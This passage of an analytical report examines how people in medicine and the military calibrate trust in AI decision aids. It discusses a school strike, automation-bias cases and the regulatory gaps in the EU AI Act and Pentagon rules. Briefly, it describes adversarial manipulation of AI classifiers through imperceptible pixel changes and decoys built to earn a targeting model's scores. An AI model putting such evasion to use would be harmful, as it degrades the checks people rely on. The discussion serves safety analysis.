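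The military then greatly expanded its use of AI. The Decoder describes the Iran war as the first in which the US military used AI for target selection at scale. Even an error-free record from smaller operations would have been weak evidence that this was safe. By the rule of three from the discussion of feedback, 1,000 strikes without a mistaken target would rule out only error rates above about 0.3%. At 1,000 targets a day, that could still mean three wrong targets every day. The military may have run stricter tests in secret, but it has published no pass mark that Maven had to meet before the war.

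### Finding out and passing it on

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. The process stalled at the next step, which was to find out why and tell the people who were still choosing targets.

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July, although his sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. An official replied that an independent inquiry had replaced it. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry had learned from interviews, so commanders planning new strikes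 may have been using the same database without knowing what had gone wrong.

Analysts may also have had reason to fear giving honest feedback. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. Analysts aren't meaningfully independent if their careers depend on pleasing the people they assess.

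Central Command has also judged its own record. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents from a newspaper article, and that only the one in Minab matched a US strike. He may be right about the other 38, but a weekend review by the command that carried out the strikes is weak evidence. Outsiders have supplied much of the public feedback. Airwars identified victims by name, and journalists used satellite images and video to show that the school had long been separate from the base and that a US missile had struck the site next to it.

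The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The investigating officer reportedly gave Central Command an initial version in April, but in early October Airwars still listed the official US position as "under investigation" and recorded that the US had conceded no civilian deaths.

Little is known about changes to procedure since the strike. Targeting experts have suggested linking the separate databases and automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents along these lines. A replacement for the old target database is years behind schedule. An automatic comparison would have had a good chance of finding this school, which had a business listing, but commanders might have bypassed the resulting warning as they had bypassed others.

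## The argument that one set of principles fits every field

Hospitals, airlines and armed forces could share one set of principles for calibrating trust if four premises were true:

1. People misjudge automated advice in similar ways in every field.
2. There is a correct answer for trust to match.
3. A measure that improves reliance in one field improves it in others.
4. The user has the time, information and authority to act on well-judged trust.

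The argument depends on all four premises. If people's mistakes differed from field to field, so would the remedies. Without a correct answer, nobody could say whether a person trusted a system too much. If measures worked only where researchers had first tested them, every field would have to develop its own. A soldier gains nothing from knowing when to doubt a system if there is no time to check it.

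### Whether people make the same mistakes everywhere

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares car drivers, airline pilots and air-defence crews. The drivers were using Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer but needs a driver ready to take over. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Even Tesla's president, who knew the product well, had admitted weeks earlier to missing exits while testing it because he was busy with emails and calls.

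Airbus and Boeing take opposite approaches to automation. Airbus sets hard limits that the pilot can't exceed, while Boeing's aircraft warn the pilot but let the pilot override them. Both kinds of aircraft are very safe, so neither approach is clearly right. Accidents still happen when pilots can't tell what the automation is doing. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. So many other alerts were going off that they didn't recognise the stall warning.

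The air-defence crews used the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two similar systems that track aircraft and missiles and can fire on their own under human supervision. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews with rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the system's wrong identification. The Navy left more decisions to sailors and taught them that parts of Aegis were prone to fail. In 1988 the crew of the Navy's USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

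These crews made opposite mistakes with similar machines in the same country's armed forces. Advice to doubt the computer might have saved the British aircraft, but it would not have saved the airliner. Research has also found both too much and too little trust in automation, as Horowitz and Kahn note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

However, Kahn and colleagues illustrate each influence with a different field, using Tesla for the user's knowledge, airliners for design, and missiles for organisational rules. To show that these influences work alike everywhere, someone would have to examine all three in each field. The researchers also chose cases that ended badly, which can't show how often other crews with the same training relied on their systems sensibly. A further case does extend the comparison to office work. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers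 because it believed a faulty accounting system, so people can defer to a machine even when they have plenty of time.

Experiments could supply the missing rates, but few have tested practitioners in high-stakes fields. Nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and about half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. The most common settings were education and ordinary work. If people made similar mistakes across these studies, one reason may be that the studies tested similar people. The West Point cadets, who had relevant training, were much harder to mislead than civilians.

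Many experiments can't establish that people misjudged anything. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only ten of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. Some researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. A participant who sensibly relied on the stated figure could look biased.

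The evidence supports the view that people in quite different fields sometimes follow automation when it is wrong and sometimes ignore it when it is right. How often they do each depends heavily on their training, the design of the system and the organisation's rules. A hospital can therefore learn from an air force what kinds of error to look for, but not how common they will be.

### Small worlds and large worlds

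Trust can match a system's accuracy only if the system's advice can be right or wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many important decisions don't meet this condition. They borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a card game, the decision-maker knows the options and everything that could happen. The probabilities may be unknown, but more information could supply them. In a large world, such as the choice of a career, some of the options, outcomes or goals are themselves unknown, and no amount of research would complete the list. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the best expected result. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

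Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a storm coming. A program correctly determines that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the program's measurement was perfectly calibrated, yet it did not help with the harder question of whether to take the shortest path at all, rather than turn back or wait for the fog to clear.

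According to Benk and Sokol, people who try to calibrate trust assume that someone can judge whether an AI's advice is correct, that the standard for judging it is stable, and that the goals and options are already settled. Suppose an eighty-year-old with cancer is considering another round of chemotherapy, and a program estimates that the treatment would add four months of life on average. The right choice depends on how she weighs four months against weeks of sickness, and she may work that out only as she discusses it. An AI that takes part in the discussion may change what she wants, and therefore the standard for judging its advice.

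Benk and Sokol would like AI to help with more than the final choice. It could help people clarify their goals or choose how to make the decision. Following a program's advice is a form of delegation, but people can also handle a difficult decision by adopting a rule in advance or proceeding in small steps. The patient might try one cycle of chemotherapy and then reconsider, which would make the accuracy of the four-month estimate less important.

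Decision theorists reply that their methods don't need every case to have one right answer, only a way to score each action under each possible state of the world. The measures that Guo and colleagues propose work this way, as do the thresholds for cancer recalls and missile strikes. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't judge a decision by its outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided well even if the day stays dry. By that standard, researchers should judge the hiker's decision by whether the left path was the best choice given what the hiker knew, not by the injury. Researchers who haven't defined a good decision can still describe what people do, or show that an AI changed it, but they can't say that people decided badly.

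Benk and Sokol answer that Guo's framework works only when someone has already defined the problem. They think Hullman's survey supports their view, since it shows how often researchers leave the problem undefined. But they object to calling all such studies merely descriptive, because that would exclude the open-ended decisions they consider most important.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hullman and colleagues ask what an experiment can prove, while Benk and Sokol ask what kind of help people need. Benk and Sokol are right that a person with well-calibrated trust can follow correct advice on the wrong question. But they offer no measure to replace calibration, and they concede that judging a decision by its process is difficult. They also overstate the extent of the large world. They call the question of which path won't lead to a head injury "ill-specified or unanswerable".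 A mountain rescue service with records of accidents on both paths in wet weather could give a rough but useful answer.

Large-world decisions also usually contain small-world questions, and calibration applies to those. A hospital can check its survival estimates against what happens to later patients. Whether the building in Minab was still part of a naval base had a correct answer, even though nobody could score a program on whether the United States should have gone to war with Iran. Calibration becomes meaningless when a system combines such questions with a choice of goals in a single recommendation. If a program recommends chemotherapy with 87% confidence, the patient can't tell what has an 87% chance of being true.

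One experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gives a practical reason to separate estimates from decisions. Participants judged, with an AI's help, whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, and no consistent rule linked their probabilities to their yes-or-no answers. People may therefore understand a risk fairly well and still make erratic decisions about it.

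### Whether a measure that works in one field works in another

Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to make the visual alerts more prominent and add checks, with the aim of keeping drivers attentive. On Flight 447, alerts were part of the problem because there were too many for the crew to make sense of. Both cases involve a person supervising an autopilot, yet more alerts could plausibly help a bored driver and harm an overwhelmed pilot. It is unclear whether the changes helped Tesla's drivers, since US regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

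The same measure can also be good in one field and bad in another when people respond to it in exactly the same way. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants saw separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations. This raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed right advice more often, in 77.4% of cases instead of 67.8%, but they overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.4% of cases instead of 43.8%. If following wrong advice is k times as bad as rejecting right advice, the net benefit per 100 decisions is

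(share of advice that is right × 9.6) − (share that is wrong × 8.4 × k)

The published rates imply that the AI was right three-quarters of the time, in which case the display would do more harm than good if k were above about 3.4. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, the threshold would be about 22. A hospital and an air force could therefore get identical results from identical tests and rightly reach opposite conclusions about whether to use the display.

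Medical and military decisions tend to differ in five ways that affect which measures work:

| Difference | Medical example | Military example | What it can undermine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who alters the inputs | Uncommon, though patients may mislead a program to get a drug | Decoys and camouflage | Confidence scores and past accuracy |
| Base rate | Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have breast cancer | The share of hostile aircraft can change within hours | What people have learned about how often an alert is right |
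| Secrecy | Researchers publish a trial's errors | Armed forces classify theirs | Shared records of rare failures |
| Who bears the harm | The patient | Civilians, friendly forces or the crew | The user's motive to check |
| Whether the decision can wait | A second radiologist can read a mammogram | A crew must respond to an incoming missile at once | Second opinions |

An adversary is the hardest of these to deal with, because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can adapt to the software used to detect it. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe how researchers made an algorithm mistake a picture of a turtle for a gun by changing pixels in ways that people can't see. They warn that such risks are greater in war, where the environment is "inherently adversarial". Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 vehicles a 95% chance of being a launcher, and 950 of them are. The enemy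 then builds 200 decoys that receive the same score, so only 79% of the 1,200 vehicles are launchers. The program hasn't changed, but an analyst who was perfectly calibrated before the decoys appeared is now overconfident.

An enemy also makes staged exposure harder. A hospital can run a program silently on live patients for months, but an air-defence unit in peacetime has no live attacks to run it on. Exercises are a poor substitute if crews know what is coming. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes Aegis tests in which threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could tell a test was about to start because other aircraft left the range. A crew could pass such a test without showing how it would cope with an ambiguous aircraft in a crowded sky.

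What users want to believe depends partly on who would be harmed by a mistake. A Patriot crew may die if it ignores a real missile, but if it fires at a friendly aircraft, it will usually kill someone else. Fear therefore gives the crew a reason to accept a warning. A radiologist doesn't have that reason, because neither kind of mistake puts the radiologist in danger. Crews and radiologists would probably react differently to being told how often their system is right.

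*Machine Failing* also cautions that safety lessons from airlines and air traffic control may not apply to combat, because armed forces have to weigh safety against military effectiveness. That is a good reason to retest a measure before using it in combat, but civilian experience is still relevant because hospitals face similar trade-offs. A screening programme that recalled every woman would be useless, even though it would miss very few cancers.

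### Triage belongs to both fields

A combat medic choosing which casualty to treat first is making a medical decision under military conditions. DARPA's In the Moment programme funds research on software that could make such choices without human oversight. It is meant for difficult domains, where DARPA says "trusted decision-makers disagree; no right answer exists". Researchers in the programme are testing whether people trust an AI more when it decides as they would.

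*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant chose between casualties in written scenarios, then saw a simulated decision-maker's choice in a similar scenario and rated how much they trusted that decision-maker. Some participants saw an explanation of each choice, some could open one by clicking a button, and the rest got none. Among those with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant.

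The link was real but weak, with agreement accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust among participants from Reddit and about 5% among those from Amazon's crowdworking site. Smith and colleagues' statistical model doesn't support their further conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision-maker. The difference was not significant, and the estimated effect of explanations was slightly larger among people who disagreed.

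Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, recruited people whose work is closer to the decisions being studied. They measured how strongly each person prioritised saving the most lives and preserving survivors' quality of life. They then showed participants decisions by AI systems with similar or different priorities, without saying that the decision-makers were AI. Among 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, similarity on either priority did not significantly predict trust.

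The researchers revised the scenarios, ran another study, and found a link for the number of lives saved but not clearly for quality of life. They then changed how they scored people's priorities, reanalyzed the same data, and found a link for both. The new scoring may well be better, but researchers who revise a measure after a disappointing result are more likely to find a link by chance, so the finding needs a test on new participants. Cohn and colleagues say their method also applies to other military work, such as rules of engagement and disaster relief, but in these studies they tested it only on triage.

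Even a strong link would mean different things in different tasks. Trusting an AI because it agrees with you is a mistake in radiology, where you may both be wrong. Researchers on the In the Moment program want to build on this tendency. A hospital that used their approach for reading mammograms would give each radiologist an AI that shares their blind spots. The radiologist might also be less likely to notice the shared errors, since earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

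Some questions in triage do have correct answers. Cohn and colleagues added a standard score of injury severity to their later scenarios, and a medical service can check such scores against who survives. A medic could therefore calibrate trust in the survival estimates and follow a policy that accountable people set in advance on how to weigh one life against another.

Researchers can test whether software follows such a policy. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in which each option reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. The AI is correct if it picks the option that matches the level someone has specified. People can then base their trust on how often the AI is correct, but the test can't show whether the specified level was right.

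### Whether the user can act on well-judged trust

The crew that shot down the British aircraft in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to engage it, according to the British inquiry. The crew of the *Vincennes* decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Crews also have to stay ready for that moment. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes an Army general who, after the Patriot shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, workload and stress can reduce or worsen automation bias, but they leave these factors out of their comparison, even though they may be the biggest difference between an air-defence crew and a radiologist.

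Poor displays can use up what little time operators have. The display on the *Vincennes* showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, sailors had to take readings at different times and compare them in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator, while their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. *Machine Failing* reports that an engineer with combat experience on similar systems had argued for an indicator of this years earlier, and had ended up screaming at his boss about it.

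The crew may also have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate report that the Navy aircraft was descending. Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* as a case in which people failed to take in correct information. If this reconstruction is right, more trust in Aegis would not have saved the airliner, because some of the crew already believed the information it gave them.

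In other cases, specialists know about a fault but the system's users don't. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in its software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it. A crew could have allowed for the fault only if someone had told them how long the computer could run before the error became a problem.

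Users also often have no say over which system they get. An Army psychologist recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it, so soldiers had to use it.

When such systems fail, investigators often concentrate on the user. The official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which developed Aegis. An engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky told Breaking Defense that when designers don't know how to handle a situation, they hand control back to a human who may have "zero chance of success". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, argues that brittle and opaque military AI is a design problem rather than an operator problem. ARI argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, and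 wants the military to certify systems before awarding contracts. *Machine Failing* cites research on military aviation accidents that found 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made while designers are still developing the concept.

The criticism of designers is mostly fair, but "largely fixed" is too strong. The Army and Navy ran similar machines very differently, so an organisation can change much after it has bought a system, including the default mode and the number of people who check a decision. The MASAI trial gave radiologists workable conditions by changing who read which mammograms, without redesigning the AI. The case studies in *Machine Failing* are also a narrow basis for a general rule, because they cover three accidents and one success, all American, and don't show how many systems with similar development histories worked safely.

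A Patriot crew with one minute to decide needs a better system or a safer default. Better design won't help when people with time and authority choose to bypass the warnings, as commanders did before the Minab strike, when someone needed to stop them.

### What is left of the argument

Each premise is true only in a weaker form. People in many fields accept bad automated advice and ignore good advice, but each field has to measure how often its own trained staff do so. Trust can be calibrated when a decision depends on a question that someone can eventually answer, but not when people are choosing what to value. A measure that works for one task is worth trying on another with similar stakes, time limits and opponents, but it has to be tested again there. Organisations have to give users time, information and authority rather than assume they already have them.

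These weaker premises justify asking the same questions in medicine and war, and comparing tasks rather than whole professions, but they can't justify a single set of rules for all of both fields. An emergency doctor with one minute to act may have more to learn from an air-defence crew than from a radiologist who can send a mammogram to a colleague.

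## What a common framework needs

Hospitals and armed forces could share a list of questions about trust in AI if each answered them with its own numbers. Several frameworks and laws already cover parts of such a list, but they differ in who must act and whether anyone can check the result.

### Existing frameworks and laws

The framework in *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides trust in military AI into trust in its purpose, data, processing, outputs and surrounding organisation. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes evaluating clinical AI from the software's design, through clinicians' reactions, to patients' safety. A third framework, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and applies to any kind of organisation.

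The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that supply high-risk AI (providers) and the organisations that use it (deployers). The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight, and its *Article 26* page sets out the deployers' duties. The US Department of Defense has its own rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

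Kahn and colleagues quote clauses on automation bias from the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, and from a May 2025 draft text of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

| | Who has to act | What it requires | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI's five kinds of trust | Nobody (advice to armed forces) | Enough trust of every kind | Very little, as it sets no measures |
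| MDEF-AI | Nobody (a proposal for health care) | Evaluation from design to patient safety | Suggested measures, but no pass marks |
| NIST framework | Organisations that volunteer | Governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks | Whatever the organisation documents |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers | A system that people can understand, override and stop | Whether the controls exist and work |
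| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Competent staff, suitable input data, monitoring, and suspension if the system seems dangerous | Logs and incident reports |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Human judgment over the use of force, and testing | Little, since most reviews are internal |
| Political Declaration and UN draft | States | Training or other measures against automation bias | Whether measures exist, but not whether they work |

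The clauses on automation bias address only overreliance, so an organisation could satisfy them by making its staff reject more advice, both good and bad. Relying too little on automation can be expensive. In an example from Balis and O'Neill, NASA feared a failure, so it underused its early Mars rovers' ability to act on their own and employed large teams of engineers to manage them instead.

Article 14 also shows how hard it is to enforce a duty about someone's state of mind. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the difficulty of enforcing this, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a provider can't control how many patients a nurse has to watch. Awareness may not achieve much, since people in Bahner's study who had only heard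 that an aid could fail checked less than those who had seen it fail. Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification is much easier to enforce. Two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

### Where the laws don't reach

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that companies need were late, so the EU postponed the duties in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

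The later date applies to medical devices, which would include many hospital alerts. The Commission had proposed lighter treatment for them, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). But Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 kept them in the high-risk group. The Commission may still limit some duties, including those in Article 14, where existing product law gives equal protection. It cannot limit those in Article 26, so hospitals would keep their own duties.

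The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The official reason is that public international law suits military AI better (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). International law requires people planning an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*), but the rule doesn't specify how sure they must be or how old their information may be. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that as fast, AI-assisted operations become normal, officers will regard fewer checks as feasible.

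Directive 3000.09 doesn't close this gap. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), it requires some weapons to pass a senior review before development and another before use. But it applies only to weapons, so it seems to leave out software that just recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software for selecting targets should count as a weapon system too.

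A new version might make that change. The 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days, but Mondaq reports that the government will publish them only "where appropriate".

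### Knowing what the system can do

The evidence supports ten requirements for a common framework. One is that any claim about what a system can do must state the conditions under which it holds, including the kinds of cases, the data, the users and the software version. Maven's average accuracy, for instance, was a poor guide to its performance in bad weather. A system's own estimate of its performance can't replace a test. Balis and O'Neill cite an Air Force targeting program that estimated its success rate at 90% when it was actually about 25%.

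An organisation also has to set a threshold for action, based on the base rate and the harm each kind of error causes. Otherwise, users will each apply their own threshold, and nobody can judge whether they relied on the system appropriately. For example, a hypothetical sepsis alert might detect 80% of cases and correctly give no alarm for 90% of patients without sepsis.

| | General ward (4% have sepsis) | Intensive care (20% have sepsis) |
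|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alert is right | 25% | 67% |
| Chance of sepsis when the alert is silent | 0.9% | 5.3% |

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary bedside check, staff should check anyone whose risk is above 1/21, or 4.8%. On the ward, every alert justifies a check even though three in four are false. In intensive care, staff should check even patients who trigger no alert.

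Karraz and Shahin call the habit of treating an AI's silence as reassurance "AI Omission Trust". They present it as a new idea that still needs testing, but it closely resembles the errors of omission that Skitka measured in the simulated cockpit. They also argue that making clinicians decide first can't prevent it, because silence gives them nothing to respond to. This is true if clinicians decide first only in flagged cases, as in the paper's chest X-ray example. But radiologists in the MASAI trial read every mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, so they had to form a view of the unmarked ones too. The habit is worth measuring, and Karraz and Shahin suggest a good way to do so by recording how often clinicians independently check patients whom the AI hasn't flagged.

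Users need a signal about each case, such as a calibrated confidence score or the system's accuracy on similar cases, because information about overall accuracy did little to improve decisions in Behzad's experiment. Balis and O'Neill add that software could warn users when its input data start to differ from earlier data, since the usual score may no longer be reliable.

The organisation must also check the age and source of the input data, since even a perfect program gives bad advice from an outdated record. The threshold for action can determine how old a record may be. If a share h of the buildings on a target list change use each year, and the record was right at first, the chance that it is still right after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. For a threshold q, the record expires after

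t = ln(q) / ln(1 − h)

Suppose 1% of buildings change use each year. With the 95% threshold derived earlier for a strike (exactly 20/21), a record expires after 4.9 years, or after 2.4 years if 2% of buildings change use each year. A record that was only 97% certain at the start would expire in less than two years, even at the 1% rate.

US intelligence reportedly had a similar rule. According to a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, staff were supposed to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but many records went years without review and leaders accepted this. Even regular reviews might not have saved the school in Minab, since staff who reviewed the building left the database unchanged. An expired record should therefore drop off the target list automatically until someone confirms it and records the evidence.

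### Expanding use and checking the results

Each increase in a system's authority needs a numerical pass mark and a stated condition for reversing the increase. Without a pass mark, a senior review depends heavily on how much the reviewers want the system. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a tool's target nominations are wrong, testers need about 60 independently verified nominations with no errors, or 93 with one error. An armed force could run a test of that size in peacetime, but the result would hold only for the conditions tested.

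Independent feedback has to go into pooled records, because one user sees too few failures to learn how common they are. The records must also be kept long enough for errors to be discovered. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a cancer that screening misses may not appear for two years. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not connect the cancer to the AI's low score. The article also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping screening logs much longer. Karraz and Shahin warn that a missed diagnosis may leave no trace of the AI if the system raised no alert. Logging low scores as well as alerts would provide that trace.

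Feedback is even slower in the military. Balis and O'Neill compare armed forces with financial firms, which frequently test their AI's judgment by trading. Armed forces do their main job only occasionally, and the effects of a decision may take a long time to appear and may have several causes.

AI systems need retesting after updates and when operating conditions change. Balis and O'Neill suggest "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rule that an aircraft must remain fit to fly long after its first inspection. But the EU's transitional rules give companies a reason to avoid changes. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties start, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The company would lose this exemption if it significantly redesigned the system to fix a flawed alert.

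### Giving people the means to refuse

Organisations should measure what people do as well as how they feel. A survey of attitudes alone would have missed the difference between the West Point cadets and the civilians. Wong and colleagues recommend reporting how well a system is calibrated alongside people's trust in it and reliance on it, all for the same task. Attitudes still matter because they help explain behaviour. For example, knowing whether a nurse ignored an alert out of distrust or for lack of time helps a hospital decide whether to provide better evidence or assign the nurse fewer patients.

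People also need time and authority to refuse advice. Article 26 requires staff who oversee AI to have authority and support, but doesn't mention time. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If checking each one takes half an hour, keeping up would require 500 analysts working at all times. An organisation that can't provide enough analysts has to slow the software down.

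Refusing is also easier when people have another way to do the work. Balis and O'Neill advise armed forces to keep procedures they can return to if AI fails. Hospitals need them too, since Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. A hospital will be reluctant to do this if its nurses no longer have another way to spot sepsis.

Finally, one named organisation must answer for the whole arrangement. Before the Minab strike, an intelligence agency kept the records, a military command chose the targets and private companies supplied the software, so each could blame another. Balis and O'Neill describe how French Army paratroopers lost confidence when machines began packing their parachutes. The army restored it by making the machines' supervisor jump with one of the parachutes, chosen at random. The people who answer for a target list or a sepsis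 alert can rarely share the danger like this, so outsiders need to be able to check their work.

### What fields can share

Medicine and the military can share these ten requirements, the ways of measuring them and a format for records. For each case, the record should include:

- the software version, the site and the conditions
- the source and date of the input data
- the system's output, including silence or a low score
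- the person's answer before and after seeing the output, where possible, and the time they had
- the verified result, and who verified it

With this information, a hospital and an air force could calculate accuracy, RAIR and RSR in the same way. Each field would still set its own thresholds and acceptable error rates, choose its sources of feedback, and decide who may see the records. A hospital could publish its results without patients' names, while an armed force could show its results to evaluators with security clearance who don't answer to the commanders using the system.

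Fields can also share the rule that when an organisation fails one requirement, it should reduce what the system may do, rather than average the failure with its successes elsewhere. Balis and O'Neill multiply their five kinds of trust, so if one is zero, the total is zero. This works better as a rule about trustworthiness than as a description of trust. An excellent confidence score can't make up for an outdated record, but commanders kept trusting a worthless record of the school in Minab.

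### A sepsis alert and a target-nomination tool

The table applies the ten requirements to the invented sepsis alert and to an invented tool that proposes buildings as targets before a military campaign.

| Requirement | Sepsis alert | Target-nomination tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Accuracy by ward, age group and version | Accuracy by type of building, sensor and weather |
| Action threshold | Bedside check if the risk is above 4.8% | Strike only if certainty is above 95%, but the base rate is unknown |
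| Signal for the single case | Risk score calibrated on local patients | Score calibrated on test sites, which an enemy can undermine |
| Stages | Silent running, then one ward, then the hospital; back a stage if accuracy falls | Known sites, then suggestions to analysts; no realistic trial before war |
| Feedback | Reviewers who can't see the alerts judge flagged patients and a random sample of the rest | Reliable for some strikes, but rare for buildings left alone |
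| Input data | No score if key measurements are too old | No nomination from an expired record |
| Retesting | After updates or changes in blood tests | After updates or changes in enemy tactics |
| Behaviour | How often staff act on right and wrong alerts, and check unflagged patients | How often analysts accept right nominations and reject wrong ones in exercises |
| Time and authority | Nurses can override the alert and still screen patients without it | Analysts can block a target, and the tool can't outpace them |
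| Who answers | The hospital | The command that orders the strikes |

The hospital can meet every requirement, though feedback will take some work because treatment can hide whether an alert was right. Silent running helps because staff can't change treatment in response to alerts they don't see. After 200 alerts on the ward, the hospital would know the share that were right to within about six percentage points, which is enough to tell whether a quarter of alerts are right or only an eighth.

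The armed force can't fully meet the requirements on thresholds, case signals, stages and feedback. Without a known base rate, it can't turn the tool's score into a reliable probability that a building is a military target. Analysts can still use the score to decide which buildings to examine first, but not to justify a strike. They have to confirm each target with evidence the tool didn't use, such as recent images or a local business listing.

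The lack of feedback also limits how much authority the armed force can justify giving the tool. A thousand strikes without a known mistake might mean that the tool is very accurate, or that nobody inspected the sites afterwards. Until the armed force knows which, analysts should keep checking every nomination.

Some officers will object that an enemy without such rules would act faster. That is a serious concern with a missile launcher that may move within minutes, but if a building has been listed for years, analysts can check it before a war begins.

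A crew facing an incoming missile can't wait, so it needs a different system and may reasonably act with less certainty. This doesn't justify a lower threshold of certainty for buildings that pose no immediate danger.

### Too vague, or a box-ticking exercise

Critics could say that rules broad enough for both a hospital ward and a war would be too vague to change anything, and existing texts support that worry. Article 14 requires measures "as appropriate and proportionate", and the UN draft calls for reducing automation bias "as much as possible". The revised AI Act tells organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but says they needn't guarantee any particular level.

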